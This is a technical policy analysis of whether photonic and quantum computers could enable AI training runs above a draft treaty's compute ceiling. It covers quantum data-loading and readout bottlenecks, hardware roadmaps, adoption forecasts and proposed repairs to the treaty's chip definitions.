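Large language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text. Take a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each one takes 17 bits, so the total is

15 × 10^12 × 17 = 2.6 × 10^14 bits

This dataset is 32 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A quantum computer that read one bit per operation, at a million operations a second, would need eight years to read it once. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) imagine a much better machine of the coming decades, with 10,000 logical qubits that each accept a bit every 10 microseconds. It would load a billion bits a second and read the dataset in three days. They put the bandwidth of a single present-day GPU at 10,000 times that, enough to read the dataset in 26 seconds.

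Spending three days loading the data would be tolerable if the machine had to do it only once, but measurement destroys the quantum state, so the input has to be prepared again for each run. Quantum random access memory, or QRAM, would avoid this by storing the data in a form that the computer could consult in superposition, meaning many entries at once, but nobody has built one at a useful scale. Aaronson adds that the memory has to be passive, because if every stored number needed its own active processor, those processors could solve the equations quickly without a quantum computer.

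### A proven advantage in memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) showed how to do without QRAM. The result is the strongest recent evidence for quantum machine learning on ordinary data, and it does not rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for classical computers.

Their method, quantum oracle sketching, uses each data sample once and then discards it. Suppose a million items are each labelled 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs an operation that reverses the sign of the amplitude of every item labelled 1. The computer receives 100 million random samples, so each item appears about 100 times. Each time an item labelled 1 appears, the computer rotates that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. After about 100 appearances, the rotations add up to about 180 degrees, which reverses the sign. The error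 is roughly the number of items divided by the number of samples, or about 1% here.

An algorithm usually needs many such operations. If it needs Q of them and tolerates a total error ε, the number of samples for N items is about

N × Q² / ε

In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, the lead author describes the square as a fundamental overhead of turning classical samples into quantum operations. With Q = 100 and ε = 1%, each item has to appear about a million times. Hoefler's future machine would take three days per pass through 15 trillion tokens, so a million passes would take about 8,000 years, although Zhao and colleagues expect that much of the work could run in parallel.

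Zhao and colleagues prove that quantum computers have an advantage in memory. For sorting items into two classes, finding the main pattern in a dataset, and solving some linear equations, a quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N, where N is the size of the problem. A classical machine that sees the same number of samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to N. If the data change over time while the underlying answer stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory also needs vastly more samples. In simulations run on ordinary computers, using film reviews and gene-activity data, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. Those classical methods were general-purpose algorithms, not the best one for each dataset.

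The practical value depends on whether memory is scarce. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with room for the whole dataset has a comparable running time in theory and may well be faster in practice. An AI company has that room, since its text fits on a few drives. The tasks covered by the proofs are also much simpler than training a language model. The classifier, for example, draws one flat boundary between two groups. Later work has extended the memory result but not the speed. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) uses the same accumulation of small rotations for data that arrive in random order, with requests for answers mixed in.

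### Why modest speedups disappear

Some quantum speedups are proven and apply to many problems. Grover's search algorithm, for instance, needs about X steps where a classical search needs X². People have proposed many uses for such quadratic speedups in machine learning, but error correction makes each quantum step so slow that the speedups do not help.

Hoefler and colleagues calculated how slowly a hypothetical future quantum computer would multiply. Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 200 operations in sequence at 10 microseconds each, or 2 milliseconds. Each multiplier occupies about 474 logical qubits, most of them used to prepare the special states that error-corrected multiplication consumes. The machine has room for 21 multipliers, so it performs 10,500 multiplications a second. By their figures, a single Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, performs 195 trillion.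 The quantum computer is therefore slower by a factor of 19 billion, even though the estimate ignores several of its overheads.

Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much arithmetic each step of an algorithm could contain if a quantum computer were to overtake one specialised classical chip within about 12 days. A quadratic speedup, where X steps replace X², allows 0.2 operations per step, less than a single multiplication. A cubic speedup allows 45,800 operations and a quartic one allows 2.8 million. Running a model with 100 billion weights on a single token takes 100 billion multiplications, about 36,000 times the quartic allowance. A training algorithm that ran the whole model at each step would therefore need an even larger speedup, or a way to avoid most of the arithmetic.

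Babbush and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, had reached the same conclusion about quadratic speedups and also found quartic ones much more promising. Both analyses favour quantum computers because they compare them with very little classical hardware. Better error correction could still change the estimates, which is one reason to monitor progress in quantum hardware.

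### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Error correction improved markedly in 2026. The best published result for storing a logical qubit is from Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 qubits made of charged barium atoms. In October, the company's researchers stored one logical qubit in 37 physical ones and lost it in only 0.0005% of error-checking rounds, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. Google's Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, had a rate of 0.0772% in comparable tests. Each increase in code size cut Helios's failure rate by a factor of about 12, which matters more than the record because it suggests that larger codes will keep reducing failures.

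Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. In September, Quantinuum measured an error rate of 0.028% per operation on two logical qubits, about a quarter of the rate without encoding (Quantum Computing Report). On 2 December, Quantinuum (2026) announced a fault-tolerant computation in which Nvidia chips calculated the error corrections while the program ran. In a separate test of the same decoding system, the error rate was 0.719% per layer of operations.

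| Test | Error rate | Length at which an error becomes as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Willow, storing a logical qubit | 0.0772% per round | 900 rounds |
| Helios, storing a logical qubit | 0.0005% per round | 140,000 rounds |
| Helios, operations on two logical qubits | 0.028% per operation | 2,500 operations |
| Helios, computation with live decoding | 0.719% per layer | 96 layers |

The number of logical qubits means little without the error rate, because an operator can lower the error rate by using more physical qubits for each logical qubit, which leaves room for fewer logical qubits. The Quantum Insider's *Illuminating Helios* (2025) reported 94 logical qubits on the same 98-qubit machine in one configuration and 48 in another that used two physical qubits per logical qubit. At 37 physical qubits per logical qubit, the machine has room for two logical qubits. Quantinuum estimates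 that 100 very reliable logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits of its type, or 900,000 in a competing superconducting design.

One of the largest computations on logical qubits so far shows the same trade-off. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes (IBM, 2026). The circuit also included 468 T gates, without which an ordinary computer could simulate it easily. IBM says that leading classical methods would take an infeasible time to do the same computation. The technical paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), reports that the computation used 76 physical qubits in total, which left very little redundancy. The researchers discarded every run in which the error-detecting code found an error. The fidelity of the remaining runs, a measure of how close they came to the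 ideal result, was at least 0.349 with 95% confidence.

Discarding bad runs stops working as computations grow. If one run in ten survives, only about one in a hundred will survive when the computation is twice as long. The task was also chosen because it is hard for classical computers to imitate. Its output is a set of random-looking bit strings, which have no use in training. The result is strong evidence that quantum computers can do some things classical ones can't, but it provides no evidence that they can train models.

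Machines that use neutral atoms or photons are also advancing. Tomašev and colleagues note that neutral atoms allow connections between distant qubits, so these machines can use codes that need fewer physical qubits for each logical one. They also list photonic quantum computers among the platforms with steadily improving qubits. For training, however, photonic machines face the same limits as the others because those limits come from the algorithms.

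### Quantum operations and FLOP

Builders describe the next machines by the number of operations they can run reliably. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts the first practical uses at 10^6 to 10^9 operations and broad usefulness at 10^9 to 10^12. The draft treaty's ceiling for a training run is 10^24 FLOP. The ratio of that ceiling to these operation counts has no clear meaning, so the factor of at least 10^15 between the ceiling and the first practical uses does not show how far quantum computers fall short.

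It overstates the quantum computer's performance on ordinary arithmetic. A quantum operation acts on one or a few logical qubits, and a 16-bit multiplication takes at least 200 resource-intensive ones. A run of 10^9 operations could therefore perform about 5 million multiplications, which an H100 finishes in 10 nanoseconds. Hoefler's future machine, running continuously, would need about 1.5 trillion years for the multiplications alone in a 10^24 FLOP run.

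For a problem that suits a quantum algorithm, the ratio greatly understates what a quantum computer can do. One quantum operation changes all the amplitudes together, and 70 logical qubits have 10^21 of them. This is how IBM's machine could go beyond classical simulation with fewer than 3,000 counted operations. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) states that quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than classical ones, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them. How many fewer depends on the problem and the algorithm.

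The two numbers also measure different things. The 10^24 FLOP is the total for a whole training run, spread over many chips and weeks. The 10^6 or 10^9 is a limit on how long one computation can be before an error probably ruins it, and the owner can rerun the machine as often as necessary. To judge whether a quantum computer threatens a limit on training, a regulator has to identify the algorithm it would run and estimate the total resources that algorithm would need.

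### Reading out the weights

Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues did that count in November for Liu and colleagues' proposal, in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026). They looked for the crossover, the model size above which the quantum computer finishes sooner than a classical one. The table gives their results for a model with only 100 nonzero weights, an assumption that strongly favours the quantum side.

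| What the comparison includes | Weights at the crossover | Running time at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear equations only | 10^3 | 10^9 seconds (32 years) |
| Also loading the input and reading out the result | 10^6 | 10^19 seconds (300 billion years) |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | 10^21 | over 10^20 seconds (3 trillion years) |

The jump from the first row to the second comes mainly from readout. The trained weights exist only as amplitudes of a quantum state, and every measurement destroys that state. Recovering r nonzero weights with error ε takes about r³/ε² successful runs. For 100 nonzero weights and an error of 1%, that is 10 billion runs. For a model with 100 billion weights, 10% of them nonzero, the same error would require 10^34 runs. Wolf and colleagues found no crossover at any size when they assumed that 10% of the weights stay nonzero.

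The last row has a different cause. Before the quantum computer can solve the equations, someone has to calculate their coefficients, which includes computing a gradient for every weight on a classical machine. This work grows in proportion to the size of the model, as ordinary training does, so the exponential advantage is lost and at most a constant-factor advantage can remain.

The exact figures are not very reliable. Wolf and colleagues assumed a classical processor that performs a billion operations a second, about a million times slower than an H100. Using an H100 instead would move the last crossover to models about a million times as large. Their quantum running time, however, may be too long, because they assumed that neither computer splits up its work and used an older, less efficient version of the quantum equation solver, as nobody has published detailed costs for the newer one.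 Finishing in 90 days instead of 10^20 seconds would require a speedup of more than ten trillion times. They also left out the preparation of the special states that dominated Hoefler's estimate, and they did not check whether the resulting model would perform well.

The two bottlenecks are more useful for judging a proposal than the dates or sizes. A future proposal would deserve a regulator's attention if it could generate the equations without computing every gradient classically and the user needed only a little information from the result. Zhao and colleagues meet the second condition for their simpler tasks, because a compact classical summary of the quantum state is enough to classify new items. A large language model is useful because of its billions of distinct weights, and no one has shown how to replace them with such a summary.

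### What quantum computers could do for AI

Tomašev and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI and have reason to be optimistic, yet they write that many real problems do not seem "sufficiently quantum shaped". The applications they consider well developed include breaking some kinds of encryption and simulating molecules and materials. These simulations could help AI by supplying training data. Quantum mechanics governs how electrons behave in a molecule, and classical computers often have to approximate it. A quantum computer could calculate some of the difficult cases accurately, and a neural network on electronic chips could learn from those examples to predict others. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that adding such data can let a classical model do things it could not do with classical computation alone. Cerezo and colleagues discuss circuits that divide the work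 in the same way, with one round of quantum measurements before an ordinary computer takes over.

Quantum computers could also process quantum states that come directly from an experiment, before anyone measures them. This avoids the loading problem because the data are already quantum. Quantum computers have a proven exponential advantage on some artificial tasks of this kind, but researchers have not yet shown a comparable advantage on a practical problem.

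AI can also help quantum computers work. Neural networks such as Google's AlphaQubit identify errors in a quantum computer, and Helios relies on Nvidia chips to correct errors as it runs. A large quantum computer may therefore include a cluster of AI chips, which could train models even if the quantum processor were no use for training.

A quantum computer could supply little training data by the standards of language models. At a million bits a second, it would need eight years to produce as much data as 15 trillion tokens contain. Its results would be most valuable to specialised models in chemistry and materials science, where a few thousand accurate examples can matter. Training would still run on electronic chips, and its FLOP would count towards a pause's limits as usual.

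## Estimating when either technology could matter at scale

Most of the dates that builders give for photonic and quantum computers fall between 2027 and 2029, and nearly all are for a first machine or product. The builders give no date for when someone will have enough of the new hardware to complete a forbidden training run, which is the date that matters for a pause.

### Four dates that forecasts mix up

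Forecasts tend to treat four milestones as one: the first working device, the first product that outsiders can buy or rent, volume production, and enough capacity to affect a pause. These can be many years apart, and their order can change. If a single Neurophos T100 met its design figures and could train models, it would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 49 days, so the first customers would have enough capacity before volume production began. A slow chip might never provide enough capacity, even in volume production.

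The word "commercial" adds to the confusion. When Q.ANT raised €62 million in July 2025, The Quantum Insider's *Q.ANT Raises €62 Million in a Series to Fund Commercialization* (2025) already called the company's processor the first commercial one of its kind in the world. In May 2026, Q.ANT (2026) named the cloud provider IONOS as its first commercial customer. The Russian site Astera reports that Q.ANT plans to offer commercial systems combining its Gen 2 and Gen 2+ cards in the second half of 2027. All three statements may be accurate, but none refers to volume production.

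Q.ANT makes its chips on a pilot line in Stuttgart that can process up to 1,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a year, according to Optica. Jon Peddie Research reports that demand exceeded the line's capacity. *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* reports that the company is not sure its suppliers could keep up with an order for 100,000 processors.

For Q.ANT, the date of a much faster chip matters more than the date of a bigger factory, because more factories would not make today's card relevant to a pause. A Gen 2 card running at half its rated speed performs 4 billion operations a second. Completing 10^24 operations in 90 days takes 1.3 × 10^17 operations a second, or 32 million of these cards. At 100 chips per wafer, the pilot line would need 320 years to make them. Q.ANT's roadmap aims for 100 trillion operations a second. About 2,600 cards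 with that rating would be enough, again at half speed, if they could train models.

### What the builders promise

According to Jacobs, Neurophos does not expect to ship the T100 before 2028, and then expects to ship thousands of units rather than tens of thousands. The company is still building a proof-of-concept chip. Bill Gates's investment firm led its $110 million funding round, and Microsoft's venture fund took part.

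The quantum companies give more dates. QuEra (2026), which builds computers from neutral atoms, expects its Libra machine to be available through Amazon's cloud in 2028, with 256 logical qubits and about a million reliable operations per computation. QuEra (2026) later described a successor designed for a billion operations, which it would first use in-house in 2028 or 2029. Quantinuum expects its fault-tolerant Apollo by 2029. IBM's *The future of computing is quantum-centric* (2026) gives 2029 for Starling, with 100 million operations, and 2033 or later for Blue Jay, with a billion. Microsoft expects commercially useful quantum computers by 2029, according to Maine Mirror's *Microsoft unveils AI-designed quantum chip, eyes 2029 debut*. PsiQuantum plans to switch on a machine in Australia in 2027 and another in Chicago in 2028, according to Jones's *Major US quantum opportunity lies in supply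 chain, PsiQuantum co-founder says* (2026). Google Quantum AI's *Our quantum computing roadmap* is organised by milestones, including a reliable operation between logical qubits and a set of 100 logical qubits.

| Builder and machine | Promised for | Kind of date | Builder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT, Gen 2 and Gen 2+ systems | Second half of 2027 | Product | €62 million from investors in 2025 |
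| Neurophos T100 | 2028 at the earliest | First product | $110 million from investors |
| QuEra Libra | 2028 | Product | Sales through Amazon |
| QuEra's successor to Libra | 2028 to 2029 | Working device | Seeking customers to design applications |
| Quantinuum Apollo | By 2029 | Product | Shares listed on Nasdaq |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | Product | Government award of up to $300 million |
| IBM Blue Jay | 2033 or later | Product | The same award |
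| Microsoft | By 2029 | Product | Government award of up to $300 million |
| PsiQuantum, Australia and Chicago | 2027 and 2028 | Working devices | A$940 million of Australian public money |
| Google | Set by milestones | Working devices | Government award of up to $1 million |

QuEra and IBM disagree by at least four years about when a quantum computer will run a billion operations. They use different kinds of qubits, so both could be right about their own designs, but the gap is a fair measure of how uncertain informed people are.

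The companies' detailed statements are also more cautious than their headlines. Quantinuum tells investors that it may not achieve its roadmap "on the expected timeline or at all". QuEra's chief commercial officer, Yuval Boger, said that the algorithms for machines of Libra's size "might not yet exist". In June, QuEra listed machine learning as a candidate use of its billion-operation machine. But the worked examples in its *The Road to Commercially Valuable Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026), updated in November, come from materials science, nuclear physics and chemistry.

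### Past promises and what arrived

Q.ANT has the best delivery record. Optics & Photonics News reported that Q.ANT launched its first processor in November 2024 and that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre had switched one on by July 2025. The company then promised to ship the second generation in the first half of 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *Q.ANT Releases New Photonic Processor for AI and HPC* (2025). In March 2026 Q.ANT announced that the new cards were running at the Leibniz centre. The IONOS installation it had planned for later that year began as a pilot in November.

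These were small promises about slow cards, so they are weak evidence of whether the company could deliver a fast one. The second generation came a year after the first and multiplied matrices more than 50 times as fast. Going from 8 billion to 100 trillion operations a second requires a further 12,500-fold increase, or 2.4 such jumps, so at the same pace the company would get there in spring 2028. That date is probably too early, because a first generation leaves a lot of easy improvements for the second.

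QuEra's product dates have slipped. In a January 2024 roadmap, QuEra (2024) promised 10 logical qubits that year, 30 in 2025, and 100 in 2026 on a machine with over 10,000 physical qubits. In 2025 it instead launched Gemini, a test machine with 260 physical qubits. It now plans a machine with over 10,000 physical qubits, Libra, for 2028, with 256 logical qubits rather than 100. QuEra also writes that research has advanced faster than it expected in 2024. That can be true despite the delays, because the research concerns working devices and the missed dates were for products.

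In 2021 PsiQuantum expected to have a commercial quantum computer by the middle of the decade, according to The Quantum Insider's *PsiQuantum Preparing to Emerge From Stealth, Expect Commercial Quantum Computer by 2025* (2021). That first date has passed. Its Australian funding, agreed in April 2024, was for a machine in 2027. According to Information Age's *PsiQuantum changes location for $1bn quantum build*, the company moved the project from Brisbane Airport to a different site in May 2026, leaving little time to build the machine by the end of 2027.

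These two delays allow a rough correction to current promised dates. QuEra promised its large machine in about two and a half years, but it will take about four and a half, or 1.8 times as long. PsiQuantum's will take at least 1.5 times as long as promised. If the machines now promised for mid-2029 are delayed by the same factors, they will arrive between late 2030 and mid-2031. Two cases are weak evidence, but this correction is better than using the promised dates unadjusted.

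Among photonic companies, changes of plan are more informative than missed dates. When Lightmatter published its processor in April 2025, it described the work as a look ahead at what may come and wrote that today's problem is "interconnecting millions of chips". Lightmatter sells optical links, so it has an interest in saying this. But it also had the best measured photonic processor and chose to sell something else, as Luminous Computing had done earlier. Ben-Shlomi, who heads an optical computing company, acknowledges in *How photonic computing can move from promise to commercialization* that optical chips are so hard to scale that some companies are turning to links instead.

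### What the independent forecasts measure

The best-known forecast for quantum computing is an annual expert survey published by the Global Risk Institute in Canada, most recently Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The American defence research agency DARPA runs a programme that checks companies' plans for useful quantum computers. Network World's *Federal quantum bet grows with DARPA's $125 million PsiQuantum award* quotes David Mooter, an industry analyst at Forrester. There is much less for photonics, but Dable-Heath's *Emerging Computing Paradigms and Future Security Threats* (2024) assessed several new kinds of computing for the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. The table also includes Kalshi, a prediction market where traders bet on future events.

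| Forecaster | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mosca and Piani's 26 experts | A quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 encryption within 24 hours | 28–49% within 10 years, 51–70% within 15 |
| DARPA | At least one company builds a quantum computer worth more than it costs, by 2033 | More likely than not |
| Mooter | A quantum computer with commercial value in limited uses, by 2030 | "Would not be surprised" |
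| Kalshi traders, January 2026 | A useful quantum computer by 2030 | Roughly 40% |
| Dable-Heath | Whether attacks using new kinds of computers are a pressing concern | Not for most, including light-based ones; quantum is the exception |

None of them asked about training AI models. Mosca and Piani asked about code-breaking because their readers have to decide when to replace their encryption. Breaking RSA-2048 takes several billion resource-intensive operations on more than a thousand logical qubits. That many operations would be enough for only tens of millions of ordinary multiplications, so a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 could still be useless for training.

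The chance that quantum computing matters for a pause is the chance of such a machine multiplied by the chance that someone finds a quantum algorithm that trains large models well. A reader who accepts 49% for the machine and guesses 5% for the algorithm gets about 2.5% within ten years. The survey has no information about the second probability, which almost entirely determines the result.

Even for code-breaking, the experts behind the average disagree widely. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* that seven of the 26 experts put the ten-year chance at 5% or less, while six put it above 70%. The range of 28–49% comes from different ways of interpreting the experts' answers, which were given as ranges. The middle option ran from 30% to 70%.

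The higher estimate has risen every year since 2022. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* gives 27% for 2022 and 31% for 2023. The estimate then rose to 34% in 2024 and 49% in the latest edition. Ivezic warns that with so few respondents, two or three changed answers can move the average a lot, but three of 26 people going from 5% to 50% would raise it by only about 5 points. The latest 15-point rise means either that many experts changed their minds or that different people answered, and the panel shrank from 32 to 26. It included nobody based in China.

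Mosca and Piani, who wrote the survey, and Ivezic, who criticizes it, all earn money from concern about quantum computers, so they have little reason to make the dates look distant. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ, where Mosca and Piani work, sells protection against quantum code-breaking. Ivezic runs a consulting firm in the same field.

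DARPA's judgement rests on better evidence, because its evaluators see confidential designs and test hardware. PsiQuantum hosted dozens of DARPA's experts for reviews and demonstrations in 2025. The agency has also grown more confident. In 2024 it set out to determine whether a useful machine was possible by 2033, and in March 2026 DARPA (2026) wrote that one "now seems likely". In October it moved four more companies into its final stage, bringing the total to six, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. IBM, one of the four, repeated its 2029 date at the time.

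DARPA's forecast is compatible with most of the companies failing. If each of the six had an independent 11% chance of success by 2033, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.89^6 = 50%

DARPA similarly argues that the obstacles differ between technologies and companies, so its optimism about the field is weak evidence for any single roadmap. Even a machine that only simulates molecules could be "worth more than it costs."

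No comparable survey seems to exist for photonic processors. The nearest thing is Ashtiani and colleagues' judgment that a competitive photonic processor is a distant goal. Dable-Heath took the same view in a 2024 assessment, though it concerns security threats.

### GPUs and TPUs as base rates

The last two kinds of chip to take over AI training are useful comparisons. Nvidia opened its graphics processors (GPUs) to general programming in 2007. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced the field that GPUs were useful for training. Nvidia released its first data-centre chip with circuits made specially for matrix products in 2017. It therefore took five years to show that GPUs worked well for training and ten to redesign them for it, even though factories were already making millions of them for gamers.

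Google's TPU spread faster. Google began using the first version in its data centres in 2015, but it could only run models. A version that could train them followed in 2017, and Google began renting TPUs to customers in 2018. But Nvidia still leads the market 11 years after the first TPU.

Google wrote its own AI software, was its own largest customer, and used chip factories that already worked. No photonic start-up has these advantages, so the two years Google took to go from an inference chip to a training chip are close to a best case. If Neurophos ships an inference chip in 2028 and repeats that pace, it would have a training chip in 2030. If the 2028 date slips by the factors calculated above, the training chip would come in 2031 or 2032.

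### A worked example of adoption

Suppose a photonic processor that can train goes on sale in 2029 and makes up 0.1% of the AI computing capacity that the world adds that year, and that its share then triples every year. After t years, its share is

0.1% × 3^t

The share reaches 10% when t is about 4.2. The share for all of 2033 is 8.1%, so on a smooth curve it passes 10% late that year. Tripling each year is fast growth, and if the share only doubled each year, it would pass 10% in early 2036.

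To convert shares into capacity, the table assumes the world adds 10 million H100-equivalents a year. This figure is illustrative and probably low, since Google's network alone can connect more than 3 million. The last column uses the draft treaty's efficiency assumptions.

| Year | Share of additions | New photonic capacity (H100-equivalents) | Time for that capacity to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
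| 2029 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 2030 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 9 hours |
| 2031 | 0.9% | 90,000 | 3 hours |
| 2032 | 2.7% | 270,000 | 1 hour |
| 2033 | 8.1% | 810,000 | 21 minutes |
| 2034 | 24.3% | 2,430,000 | 7 minutes |

The share in the first row is already serious for a regulator, although an investor would look for the year when it becomes large. A 90-day run at the draft's ceiling needs about 130 H100s, or 0.0013% of one year's additions. The photonic capacity sold in 2029 would be 77 times that, even though most market reports would leave the product out.

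Market share would also be misleading under a pause because the total market would shrink. If a pause cut yearly additions to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same 10,000 photonic units would make up 10% of the market with no increase in sales. A pause would also change what buyers would accept. In an open market, a photonic processor has to beat Nvidia's on price and convenience. A developer who can't legally use electronic chips for a large run might accept a machine that costs five times as much and is difficult to program, so forecasts based on ordinary competition would predict adoption too late.

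However, capacity affects a pause only if it can train models and someone who wants to break the rules controls enough of it. Ten thousand units spread over hundreds of companies that run chatbots would be a much smaller problem than 130 units in one building. A high TPP also doesn't guarantee that a chip is useful for training, since a chip like the T100 may be slow at the 16-bit steps.

The model does not work for quantum computers. They would matter only with the right algorithm, and then one machine might be enough, so a regulator would learn very little from counting them.

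### Whether AI could shorten the dates

AI is already helping to build both kinds of quantum hardware that their makers describe as close to market. Microsoft used AI to help design its newest quantum chip. PsiQuantum uses a machine-learning program called PRISM to correct errors in its photonic design, and has adapted the program to run quickly on AMD's chips, according to *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum* (Popa, 2026).

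How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. The formula for a partly optical computer applies here as well. Suppose a machine is seven years away, half of the remaining work is design, simulation and software, and AI makes that half ten times as fast. The wait becomes

7 × (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) = 3.85 years

A machine due at the end of 2033 would then arrive in autumn 2030. Even infinitely fast design would only bring it forward to mid-2030, because factories still have to make the chips and engineers have to cool, connect and test them. Half is a guess at the share of the work that AI can speed up. The share may be smaller for photonic processors, whose largest problems include light loss and differences between manufactured chips.

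Theory can advance much faster than hardware because it doesn't depend on building factories. In 2019 the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits. By May 2025 it was under a million, and in early 2026 a new design brought it below 100,000 under aggressive assumptions, as Ivezic recounts. The estimate fell 200-fold in seven years without any change in the hardware. Progress on quantum training also depends on theory, because no suitable algorithm is known. An AI model has already found the central proof of one important result in this area, so a suitable algorithm could appear without warning, or AI could prove that none exists.

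Faster research would also improve electronic chips and training methods, so in an open market it would not necessarily bring photonic processors closer to overtaking electronic ones. It might do so under a pause that let existing models keep running but limited research only on electronic chips, because engineers would then use those models to work on the alternatives.

### Events that should change an estimate

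On this evidence, photonic processors could carry out a training run forbidden by the draft treaty in about 2030 at the earliest, and only if Neurophos or a competitor meets every target. The mid-2030s or later is more likely, and it may never happen. Useful fault-tolerant quantum computers will probably exist by the early 2030s, but they would not matter for training without a new algorithm. These estimates should change if the events below occur.

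| Event | How it should change the estimate |
|---|---|
| Outsiders confirm that Neurophos's test chip reaches its planned speed and power | Makes fast photonic inference likely around 2030; changes the estimate for training only if the weights can also change quickly |
| A network with several million weights learns through optical hardware and matches its digital equivalent | Turns photonic training from a research problem into an engineering one |
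| A photonic processor completes real training steps as fast as an H100, with conversion and memory included | Enough capacity to affect a pause could follow within two or three years |
| A large chip factory accepts an order for thousands of photonic processors | Brings volume production forward; unimportant if the chips are as slow as Q.ANT's current card |
| A leading AI developer buys photonic processors for training | Strong evidence, because the buyer will have tested them privately |
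| Another leading company gives up optical computing for optical links | Moves the photonic dates back |
| Someone publishes a quantum training method that needs neither classically computed gradients nor a full readout of the weights | Makes the quantum hardware dates relevant to a pause for the first time |
| QuEra's Libra or Quantinuum's Apollo arrives on time | Makes other quantum roadmaps more credible; barely changes the estimate for training |

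All of these events are public, but the first capable machine might be kept secret. Mosca and Piani asked their experts about secret work by governments and companies. Most of the 22 who answered thought it could shift the date for code-breaking by two years or more, and 27% thought the shift could be more than three years. A similar margin seems sensible for photonic processors, so a regulator who expects to need new rules by 2030 should have them ready by about 2028.

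## Checking and revising a pause's legal definitions

A pause may have to cover new kinds of hardware by 2030, so its definitions need to apply to photonic and quantum computing too. Existing laws and proposals were written with electronic chips in mind, and their wording leaves several gaps.

### The draft treaty's 28-nanometre rule

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which are integrated circuits made with a process at least as fine as the 28-nanometre generation. The subset covers chips designed mainly for AI, and may include other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for it. Read literally, this definition excludes any chip made with a coarser process, however fast it is.

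Optical parts often come from coarser processes than advanced transistors do. The infrared light in these chips has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, so the waveguides are hundreds of nanometres wide and gain little from the finest printing. GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, makes silicon photonics on 45- and 90-nanometre lines. Q.ANT makes its optical chips from lithium niobate, a crystal, on a pilot line that does not print advanced transistors. The optical part of Microsoft's analog computer consists of separate lights, a liquid-crystal panel and detectors rather than an integrated circuit.

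Some of these machines still fall under the definition because of their electronics. Lightmatter's package contains control chips made on a 12-nanometre process, which count as advanced. Whether its optical arrays also count depends on whether "integrated circuit" means the whole package or each die, which the draft does not settle. If it means the package, the full TPP of 1,048 counts. If it means each die, the optical dies could fall outside the definition, and the control dies would count only for the arithmetic they do themselves, which includes very few of the multiplications.

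A photonic processor fast enough to matter to a pause will probably also need fine electronics. The T100's electronic circuits would have to handle the 16-bit arithmetic and the memory, and circuits coarser than 28 nanometres could hardly do this at a useful speed. The rule would therefore cover many dangerous machines by luck. An owner could still argue that an optical array in a separate box is not a chip under the treaty.

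The definition covers only a quantum computer's supporting electronics. In Helios, for example, it covers the Nvidia chips that correct errors but not the barium atoms that do the computing, because the atoms are not an integrated circuit.

The drafters evidently wanted wider coverage. They write in their notes that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that inspectors must monitor any cluster above the limit that someone could configure to train or run AI. That would include photonic processors. However, the notes carry less weight than the treaty's text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the terms and turn to drafting materials mainly when the text is unclear. The simplest repair is to move the note into the definition and delete the sentence that makes AI chips a subset of advanced ones. The 28-nanometre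 line could stay in the controls on selling ordinary advanced chips to countries outside the agreement.

The unit of capacity also needs repair. The draft gives the capacity of 16 H100s both as 15,824 trillion FLOP per second and as a TPP of 253,184. The two agree for an H100 working at 16 bits, but they diverge for a machine that works at 4 bits. (The figure 15,824 is also the TPP of a single H100, because 16 chips and 16 bits both multiply 989. A careless reader could set the limit 16 times too low.)

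| How one T100 is counted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations only | 0.2 |
| TPP at 4 bits | 119 |
| All operations, whatever their precision | 475 |

The owner of a T100 would choose the first row, and could also argue that one machine is neither a "set" of chips nor a "networked cluster", the draft's terms. Both arguments would fail if the definition referred to "one or more devices" and gave a single formula.

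### What counts as an operation

The draft's rules for training totals work better than its rules for chips. They count the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 four-bit operations therefore counts as 10^24 FLOP, not a quarter of that, and a developer can't lower its total by claiming that an optical multiplication is imprecise. The definition of a training run is also independent of hardware, because it covers any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, by gradients or another method of search or learning.

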